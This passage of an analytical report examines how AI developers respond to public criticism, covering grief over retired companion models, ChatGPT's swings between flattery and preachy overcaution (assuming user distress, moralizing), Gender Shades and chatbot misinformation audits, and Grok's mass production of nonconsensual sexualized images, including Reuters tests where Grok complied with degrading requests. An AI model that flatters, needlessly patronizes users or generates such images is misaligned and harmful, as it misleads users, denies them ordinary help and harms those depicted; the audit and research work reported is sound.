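| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

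The removal is the likely cause, because there was no comparable shift toward negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labeled sad, they found explicit sadness in only 65, and in 40 the writer linked it to having lost the companion altogether. The mental health figures are based on a small number of posts, and people who were content had little reason to write.

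Two experiments then tested whether an update could cause such reactions. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them scored 51 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who read that nothing had changed. When the company also offered a way to return to the old version, the score after a cold update fell to 39. But the offer slightly raised mourning among people whose companion had stayed the same, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

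The other experiment tested reactions to improvements among 302 users. Mourning was a little higher for a companion that understood language better than for one that hadn't changed, at 21 points against 14, but it reached 40 for a companion that had become able to love hundreds of other users at once. Both experiments measured reactions to an imagined update, which may be weaker or stronger than reactions to a real one.

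A later paper by De Freitas and colleagues, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, extended the work to ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika change and the GPT-5 launch. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on Replika forums and 15% on ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

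De Freitas cautions that such words are not a diagnosis and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average. The smaller rise for ChatGPT fits its role as a general assistant, but any rise is striking because OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, offers a reason: members often became attached unintentionally while using a chatbot for something else. A developer therefore cannot tell from the kind of product it sells which users will grieve over an update.

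### From one complaint to its opposite

OpenAI has tried to find a tone between GPT-4o's and GPT-5's. In August 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, it said it was making GPT-5 warmer, but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". The table lists the main complaints about ChatGPT's manner and what OpenAI did about each.

| When | Complaint | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o flatters | Prompt edit, then rollback |
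| August 2025 | GPT-5 is cold | Return of GPT-4o, promise of a warmer GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is overfamiliar | Check of its verbal habits |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 is preachy and assumes distress | New model, GPT-5.3 Instant |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT uses people's names too often | Instruction to use names less |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 never uses names | Further fix in December |

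The last two rows are the clearest case of a swing, because the trait is easy to count, the complaints are opposites and the company admitted the connection. In September 2026, users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name. After GPT-6.2 came out in November, one user reported six conversations in which the chatbot never used their name. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports that OpenAI's Justin Bleuel, when announcing a fix, said the company had told the earlier model to cut down on names and had "overcorrected". That instruction may have suited the older model, and the new one may have followed it more strictly.

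Warmth is harder to judge because nobody outside OpenAI measured it on the same scale in each version, and different people may have complained about each one. GPT-5 was less flattering by design, and OpenAI says that requests for GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1, which users then found overfamiliar. That sequence looks like a swing from flattering to cold and back toward too friendly.

The complaints of early 2026 may also have resulted from a correction. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of emotional distress more accurately, with guidance from mental health experts. By March 2026, users were saying that ChatGPT "infantilized" them by assuming they were panicking when they only wanted information, and Entrepreneur reported that some had canceled their subscriptions. OpenAI has not linked the complaints to that training, and they concerned a later model,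 GPT-5.2. But a model that is more sensitive to signs of distress will probably also detect distress in users who are not upset.

OpenAI responded by announcing four changes to the tone in under eight weeks. On 22 January 2026 it edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational, and on 10 February it made the model "more measured and grounded". On 3 March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said would moralize less and drop phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." An update on 16 March cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe".

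The evidence that the corrections worked comes mainly from examples that OpenAI chose. In one, from *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), someone asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI praises the new model for leaving this out, but the new answer still contains similar, less conspicuous reassurance. It says near the start that the cause is usually not "something wrong with them", and near the end that it is "Not a personal failure." In another example, about baseball, the new model ends by offering to explain "an interesting signal", much like the teasers that OpenAI set out to reduce 13 days later.

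Complaints about flattery also continued. In June, The Irish Times' *I've told AI countless times to quit that servile tone* (2026) reported that the chatbot groveled further when asked to stop. In September some users said the flattery was as bad as ever, although five tests in TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* suggested otherwise. People were calling ChatGPT servile only months after others had called it preachy. A model can be both at once, for example when it tells a user "you're not broken" unprompted.

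Part of the difficulty is that developers cannot set a model's tone precisely. When users complained in late 2023 that ChatGPT had become lazy, Altman replied that OpenAI had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended the change. OpenAI announced a remedy in February 2024, about two months after acknowledging the complaints. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, quotes Altman's remark that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities. If so, a developer that retrains a model to be slightly warmer may easily make it much warmer or change it in some other way.

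### Whether a company should give way

The case for a quick reversal starts from users' dependence on a product that the company encouraged them to use. People had built working routines and, in some cases, much of their emotional lives around it. Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models that people relied on for their work "was a mistake". De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that letting users return to the old version reduces their distress, but that avoiding the abrupt change would work better. Users can do little to protect themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It describes people writing behavioral instructions to preserve a companion's character, which a model update can still disrupt.

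However, the people who protest are not always the people most at risk. Days before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a delusion is unlikely to complain that it agrees too much, and may well want it back after it is replaced. Relatives may object, sometimes in court, but only later. Users who are better off with the new model have no reason to petition. If a company responds to the volume of protest in the first 24 hours, it will hear mostly from users who miss the old model.

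Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that both concerns can apply to the same person. A chatbot should be more careful when someone asks whether to leave a partner, but a person who already relies on it for such advice may be hurt when it suddenly stops giving any.

Advance notice would resolve some of this conflict. If the Syracuse researcher is right that the forced switch mattered more than attachment, OpenAI could have avoided much of the August protest by running both models side by side for a few months, as Platformer recommended. Platformer made an exception for models that pose a risk of catastrophic harm. GPT-4o posed a different kind of danger, one that was serious for a small number of people and hard to see from outside. A longer transition would also expose those people to that danger for longer.

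Luka restored the feature only for users with early sign-up dates. This respected their reliance on it without extending it to new users, but a sign-up date doesn't show a person's age, so protecting minors still depended on age checks. OpenAI targeted the risk more precisely by passing sensitive conversations to a newer model and leaving GPT-4o available for other uses, though this also took away the responses that some of the most attached users valued most.

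OpenAI's stated reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and later for retiring it, were mostly about demand. Altman said that usage would determine how long the model stayed. In its January announcement, the company cited the 0.1% figure and the improved alternatives but didn't mention delusion or dependency. Usage figures don't measure how many of the people who want a model are harmed by it, because a person who has come to depend on it counts as a satisfied user.

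## Tests repeated before and after public criticism

To learn whether a model's behavior has changed, someone has to test it, publish the result and run the same test again later. Usage figures and petitions show only what people want from a model. The closest thing to a controlled before-and-after comparison predates today's chatbots and involves software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman.

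### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that classify faces as male or female: IBM's, Microsoft's, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Developers usually tested such software on photographs mostly of lighter-skinned men, so a service could score well even if it often failed on everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from portraits of members of parliament in African and European countries. About 45% of the faces were women's, and about 46% had darker skin. The researchers scored the services separately on each combination of gender and skin type.

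Buolamwini and Gebru ran the first test, the Gender Shades audit, in May 2017. On 19 December they privately sent the paper, with the company names left out, to the three companies whose products they had tested. The New York Times named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the results at a conference two weeks later. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

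| Company | New version, days after private notice | New version, days after public naming | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 14 | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 189 | 137 | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 190 | 138 | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | Not named | Not named | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not named | Not named | Not tested | 31.4 points |

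The error gap is the difference between a service's highest and lowest error rates across groups. In May 2017, IBM's software misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, a gap of 34.4 percentage points. In August 2018, the rates were 16.97% and 0.26%, a gap of 16.71 points. Across the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points.

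IBM released its new version four months before the other two companies but improved the least. On a similar set of photographs, IBM itself had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer.

IBM released its new version more than two months after the private notice and two weeks after the newspaper article, which was the first public objection. The longer figure describes the engineers' work better, because they probably could not have built and tested a new version in two weeks. The dates of the repairs are even less certain, because the auditors retested all three services on a single day, six months after IBM released its new version.

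### How much the audit explains

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit motivated the companies it named, and some details support them. IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and the improvements were largest for the group whose treatment the audit had criticized most. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6% in 2018, within the range of 6.2% to 12.1% that Buolamwini and Gebru had found for the named companies in 2017.

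But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as fast. The researchers also chose the two deliberately, Amazon because police forces were using its software and Kairos because it had taken a public interest in the audit. Kairos's chief executive had written about the findings in the press, so the company knew of the criticism even though the audit hadn't named it. With three companies in one group and two in the other, a single unusual company could change the comparison.

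Some of the improvement may also have come before the criticism. Seven months passed between the first test and the private notice, and the companies could have been working on better versions throughout. A test in December 2017 would have separated that progress from any later improvement. The audit is good evidence that public criticism affected what the companies worked on and how they presented that work, but weaker evidence of how much the criticism improved accuracy.

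The repair was also narrow, because a company could have fixed its gender classifier without fixing errors in face matching, which is deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs on that task. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Access to face recognition software changed later still, in June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism and policing. IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling their software to the police, at least for a time.

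### Chatbots and false news claims

Chatbots are harder to retest than face classifiers. Auditors can reuse the same portraits for years, but questions about the news go out of date, and a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. Auditors who reuse old questions risk testing only how the chatbot handles old news, but if they write new ones, they can't be sure that a change in the score comes from the chatbot.

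NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests the leading chatbots on ten new false claims in circulation each round. It prompts them about each claim in three ways, ranging from a neutral question to a request for help spreading the claim. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025.

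The rise came with a drop in refusals, which many users had wanted. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 and never did a year later. They had also gained access to the web, which made some answers more useful but exposed the chatbots to propaganda sites, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved depends on how harmful a refusal is compared with a falsehood. When a claim was invented to deceive people, repeating it seems clearly worse than refusing to answer.

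NewsGuard's audits also offer a rough test of whether publicly naming chatbots improves their scores soon afterward. For a year, NewsGuard published only combined scores, to encourage the companies to cooperate. In September 2025 it released the scores of individual chatbots because "the stakes have grown too high" (NewsGuard, 2025).

| Round | Chatbots tested | Answers repeating a false claim |
|---|---|---|
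| August 2024 | 10 | 18% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% |
| August 2025, with chatbots named | 10 | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | More than 28% |

The last two rows show an improvement, but the score also varied widely between June and August 2025. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, counted false claims in 94 of 330 answers (28%) in June, almost the same rate as in January. The score was 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% in August. Each round tests only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten points to the score, which could easily explain swings of this size. The figure from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) is therefore compatible with naming having some effect or none.

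Each chatbot's score is based on about 30 answers. Google's Gemini went from about 7% to 17% between August 2024 and August 2025, which amounts to three more wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude stayed at 10%, as Notebookcheck reports, and the French company Mistral's chatbot stayed at 37%, according to Euronews (2025). With so few answers, only the largest changes mean much. The Decoder highlights Perplexity, a search chatbot that debunked every false claim in 2024 and repeated nearly half of them a year later.

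### Two rounds of BBC tests

The BBC found a more encouraging trend. In December 2024, its staff asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot 100 questions about the news, telling them to use BBC sources where possible. BBC journalists judged that 51% of the answers had significant issues, such as factual errors or sources that did not support the claim. The BBC published these results in February 2025, then tested the same four chatbots again in late May and early June with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) compares the BBC's portion of the new answers with those from the first round.

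| Significant issues in BBC tests | December 2024 (362 answers) | May and June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Too little context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce the drop from 51% to 37%, but it could plausibly explain the smaller drop in accuracy problems. That smaller drop came from Copilot and Gemini, whose rate of accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. Gemini still had serious sourcing problems in 47% of its answers, roughly as before, while Copilot's rate fell from 27% to 10%.

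The BBC used paid or business versions of three of the chatbots in the first round and free versions of all four in the second. Free versions are often less capable, so the comparison may understate the improvement. Some of the questions had also changed. All four companies had received the same criticism, so there was no uncriticized group for comparison, and the retest came less than four months after publication. The companies were also releasing new models regardless of the criticism. The BBC's figures show that the answers improved after its criticism, but they don't establish that the criticism was the cause.

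Results outside Britain were worse. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers and found significant issues in 45% of them. Gemini's rate was 76%, mostly because of missing or wrong sources.

### Flattery in successive models

There is no comparable series of outside tests for flattery. OpenAI built its own test, choosing the prompts and doing the scoring itself. When it announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts written to provoke them. The 14.5% was for the version of GPT-4o then in use, several months after the April rollback, so it also gives some idea of how much flattery remained after the rollback.

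Outside researchers have mostly compared many models at one time instead of following one product through its updates. In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Flattery was evidently still common half a year after the April complaints, but a single round of tests cannot show whether it had declined since then.

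### Correcting one answer at a time

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tried to measure how quickly individual errors disappear. From February 2026, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterward. Full Fact (2026) lists 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after it. Five of the six had persisted. For example, two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II space mission. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was mayor.

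Many of the other errors disappeared within days, and the chatbots often cited Full Fact's own article. In those cases the chatbot found the article through a web search, so no developer needed to do anything. This is among the fastest forms of correction on record, but it corrects only the claim in the article. The chatbot is no better at recognizing the next fake photograph, and its answer may change again if the search returns different pages.

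Google and OpenAI both objected to the method. Full Fact had tested the models through the API, and Google said some of those models were out of date. Google also said that when it tried the same claims on its public website, the site "consistently debunked" them. Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it, so it doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier. The objection still has some merit, because Grok's API and website have differed widely.

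Companies can also fix a model's behavior on the exact questions a critic sends them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in July 2026, in which six chatbots answered 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above Microsoft's Bing search results did worse, failing in most cases where they appeared. NPR sent Microsoft the failed searches, and by the time the story came out at the end of August, those searches no longer produced a summary. Repeating the same searches would therefore show no errors. Rewording them would show whether Microsoft had improved the summaries or just switched them off for those searches.

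On 28 June 2015, a month after Google launched its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné posted a screenshot showing that the app had labeled pictures of Alciné and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas". A Google engineer replied within hours. The company soon stopped the app from using the label at all, and it kept this shortcut in place for years.

In January 2018, Wired magazine loaded tens of thousands of pictures into Google Photos, including many of animals. The app could find pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked the word "gorilla" since 2015. New York Times reporters repeated the test in 2023 with a smaller set of pictures and found that the app still could not find a gorilla. Google said the benefit of restoring the label did not outweigh the risk of harm.

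The block resolved the immediate complaint, because the app never repeated the insult. But outsiders could no longer check whether Google's software had learned to distinguish dark-skinned people from apes, since the app gave the same empty result either way. The companies named in the Gender Shades audit took between 66 and 190 days to release new versions, but outsiders could score the answers those versions gave.

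### Giving developers a deadline

The private notice that Buolamwini and Gebru sent in December 2017 followed a custom from computer security called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a date for publishing it. The maker can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report. Google's security researchers usually allow 90 days. The companies in the Gender Shades audit had 52 days before the newspaper article. IBM released its new version the day before the conference presentation, in time for Buolamwini to mention it. Microsoft and Face++ released theirs four months later.

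NewsGuard took a softer approach, scoring chatbots for a year without naming them and setting no deadline for any company. It then named the chatbots, after their combined score had worsened.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, recommended a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a central body to pass each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw. With a central body, people who find flaws would not have to search for each company's reporting channel, a problem *FLARE-AI* described.

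Secrecy before publication is easier to justify for some flaws than for others. If a certain wording gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, publishing it right away helps people who want the weapon. Reporting that a face classifier fails on darker-skinned women gives attackers little, and it could help the people being misclassified, who otherwise keep facing unexplained errors while the flaw is disclosed only in private. A fixed 90-day delay for every flaw would ignore this difference.

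There is also no clear test of whether an AI flaw has been fixed. A security researcher can usually rerun an attack to see whether it still works, but a chatbot may answer the same question well on one attempt and badly on the next. A useful report would therefore include how often the failure occurs and what rate would count as fixed. It would also have to describe the flaw without revealing every test question, because a developer that has them all can block those questions without fixing the flaw. Raji and Buolamwini avoided this problem because the companies had not received the benchmark photographs before the August 2018 retest. Someone reporting a chatbot flaw could do the same by sending the developer some of the failing questions and keeping the rest for the retest.

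## Grok's image editing in January 2026: what accumulated during the delay

Repeated tests can show whether a system has improved, but not how much disputed material it produced while its developer was deciding what to do. In the case of Grok in January 2026, users of X asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs, and its account posted the results as public replies. Researchers could therefore collect and date the images and estimate how many appeared before X and its owner, xAI, acted.

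### From the first warning to the restrictions

In early May 2025, Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, warned publicly that when users asked Grok to remove women's clothes, it returned pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. xAI later allowed more sexual content. In August it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for not-safe-for-work material, according to TechSpot. On 19 September the European Commission sent X questions about Grok, some of them about its antisemitic posts that summer, IT-Online reports.

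X introduced a new photo-editing feature on 29 December, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) describes users flooding Grok's account with requests to undress women and children or pose them sexually.

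Objections followed within days. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December. On 2 January, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok had posted since Christmas Day. About 53% showed people in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

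*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by the next day, Grok's account had posted "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The post was not itself a change, and X's early statement put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated as if they had uploaded it.

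X made its first change on 9 January, when it limited image generation to paying subscribers. (Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January, perhaps because of time zones.) Most users lost access, and X had payment details for the rest. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that payment details would not reliably identify abusers, because people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods.

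Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Both countries had restored access by early February. On 14 January, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use Grok's public account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

X's response looks fast or slow depending on which objection starts the clock.

| Starting point | Until the paid-only limit, 9 January | Until the wider restrictions, 14 January |
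|---|---|---|
| Koltai's warning, early May 2025 | About 8 months | About 8 months |
| Copyleaks's count, 31 December | 9 days | 14 days |
| Press reports, 3 January | 6 days | 11 days |
| First contact from Ofcom, the British regulator, 5 January | 4 days | 9 days |

Response latency is about eight months if Koltai's warning counts as the first objection. It probably should, because the requests and the resulting images were much the same in May and in January, although the new feature made the images easier to produce. xAI may have tightened its safeguards in between, in which case the problem had returned by January and the eight months were not one continuous delay. The nine-day figure measures only how quickly X reacted once the requests had surged.

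### How researchers estimated the number of images

The most widely quoted figure, about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classified an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

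With the help of AI, the group put 12,995 of the 20,000 images, or 65%, in that category, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group applied this share to the full total to estimate 3,002,712 such images. It used the same method to estimate 23,338 sexualized images of likely children, based on 101 in the sample.

With a random sample of this size, chance would usually shift the larger figure by no more than about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is much less certain because it rests on 101 images. Chance alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age from a picture.

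Conger and colleagues arrived at 1.8 million by a different route.

| | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) | 31 December to 8 January (9 days) |
| All images from Grok | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January |
| People counted | Men, women and children | Women |
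| Share sexualized | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimate | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The reporters took their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

The difference in dates explains little of the gap between the two estimates. If 65% of the newspaper's 4.4 million images were sexualized, the total would still be almost 2.9 million. Who was counted matters much more, since The Independent reports that almost 2 million of the images in the CCDH estimate showed women, which is close to the newspaper's figure. The newspaper's 41% was also a conservative minimum, while CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear.

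Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. A reader might therefore suspect CCDH of choosing a broad definition to embarrass an opponent. That is less of a worry for the main finding, because the newspaper used its own data and methods and closely agreed with CCDH about women.

### What the estimates did not measure

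Neither estimate measured consent. CCDH did not examine the prompts behind the images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so it could not distinguish people who requested bikini pictures of themselves from people who requested them of somebody else. Musk's own bikini picture, which he chose to share, would count as sexualized under the group's definition. The totals also don't show how many different people appeared in the images, how many users saw them or how many of the images broke a law.

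Among 50,000 posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's data, about 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. This is limited evidence about consent, because many of the posts had nothing to do with images and the person who posts a photograph is not always its subject. Still, it shows how easily one user could call on Grok under another's picture. In several cases Bouchaud documented, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, and other users then asked Grok to sexualize them.

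The totals also cover only what Grok's account posted on X, not images that people made privately in the Grok app or on its website. Nobody outside the company can count those private images unless users share them. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, said people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

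### What one day of delay cost

If a system produces disputed material at a steady rate, exposure is simply that rate multiplied by the length of the delay. Three million images over 11 days is about 190 a minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so each day of delay would add

190 × 1,440 = 273,600 sexualized images.

About 2,100 of them would show children, by the CCDH estimate. If X had stopped the images on 3 January, when the press was already reporting complaints, instead of six days later, it would have prevented about 1.6 million of them, more than half of the total.

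But the rate rose from about 24 images a minute to about 340 after Musk's post. Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The two organizations' totals also suggest an increase. CCDH counted about 4.6 million images over 11 days, and the newspaper attributed at least 4.4 million to the last nine. If both are right, Grok made at most about 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December and almost 500,000 a day afterward.

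The share of sexualized images may have changed too. It was roughly half in Bouchaud's sample, which ended on 1 January, and 65% in the CCDH sample. Genevieve Oh, another researcher who tracked Grok's output, put it at 85% in early January. The figures suggest a rise but don't establish one, because they are based on different definitions.

Musk's post is the clearest reason for the surge, because it showed a very large audience what the feature could do. Each public reply then showed it to everyone reading the conversation. Press coverage and complaints may also have drawn in more users, though nobody has separated these effects.

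Introducing the limit one day earlier would have prevented only the sexualized images Grok produced on the last day before it, and that number could have been well above or below the average of 273,600. Introducing it a few days earlier, before 31 December, might have prevented nearly the whole surge. Applying the same average back to May gives about 68 million sexualized images by 9 January, which is far too high, because in late December Grok was still making only about 35,000 images of any kind a day.

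The calculation also assumes that a change stops all production of the images and that nobody makes them elsewhere. The paid-only limit substantially reduced the number of images but let subscribers continue for five more days, which neither estimate covers. Some of the people it excluded probably turned to Grok's app or other undressing tools. They would have had more trouble showing the results to the victim and the victim's followers, so even a partial stop would have reduced the harm.

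Pictures Grok has already posted can also keep spreading after its developer fixes the model. Most of the material Bouchaud collected was still available on X on 2 January. For the people pictured, the delay lasted until X deleted the images, and no outside count shows how long that took.

### Testing Grok after the restrictions

The January restrictions worked on Grok's public account, though imperfectly. A week after X announced them, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Outsiders had therefore verified a large reduction within 22 days of 31 December.

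Reuters tested the separate Grok chatbot, where users make images in private. Nine of its reporters asked for sexualized images while telling the chatbot that the people in them had not consented, according to its report *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The six men and three women, based in the United States and Britain, used photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They invented scenarios in which the subject was a friend, a colleague or a stranger.

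| Test dates | Prompts | Sexualized images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. One reporter asked for a picture of a shy colleague in a bikini to share around the office as a joke. Grok produced it. The reporter then said that the colleague had been abused as a child and asked for a more humiliating pose, and Grok supplied two.

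The success rate fell between the two rounds, but there were so few prompts that the drop could easily be chance, and X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything in between. Refusals were also hard to interpret. Sometimes Grok gave no reply, returned an error message or produced images of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test does not show how Grok would have handled those requests.

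Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Other companies had already built models that refuse such requests, so xAI was not waiting for a technical breakthrough.

X had restricted Grok's public account, the part of the product that everyone could see, but not its app or website. The results therefore do not mean that those restrictions had failed. Four weeks after the first objections of the new wave, no repair to the private chatbot had been verified, so its case remained censored.

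### Which pressure came before each change

By the time X introduced the paid-only limit, users, researchers and journalists had been complaining for more than a week. France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were among the countries investigating. Ofcom (2026) says it contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave the company until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in Britain. X answered on time and announced the limit around the same day.

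The timing suggests that Ofcom's deadline mattered, since a company that has to describe its precautions to a regulator has a strong reason to have some ready. But several governments were pressing X in the same week, and public anger was growing. Any of these pressures could have led X to the same decision without Ofcom.

More legal pressure had built up before the restrictions of 14 January. Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access, so X lost users immediately, and Ofcom had opened its formal investigation on 12 January. Critics had also dismissed the paid-only limit as inadequate. The content of the change is better evidence of X's motive than the dates are. X announced further restrictions in jurisdictions "where such content is illegal", a condition that fits a response to legal risk much better than a response to users' disgust.

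X's decision to restrict the public account and leave the private chatbot alone is harder to interpret, because public images caused most of the outrage and also exposed X to laws about what platforms distribute. Either concern would have led the company to restrict the public account first. The European Commission opened its formal case on 26 January, too late to have caused either change, although X could have anticipated it.

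X also had a reason to wait. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of surging traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and they may not have been the main cause, but X still risked losing some of that traffic if it restricted a heavily used feature.

Staffing may have contributed to the delay. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that internal documents suggest the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had only two or three members for most of 2025. Vergnolle, who studies the regulation of online platforms, argues that the company deliberately sacrificed safeguards for speed, edginess and market value. The refusals by rival chatbots support the view that xAI had a choice, but they do not show why it made the one it did.

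### Legal consequences up to December 2026

The legal cases have moved far more slowly than the changes to the product. Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, the British law that requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom called the January restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the case open. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to block access to the site in Britain.

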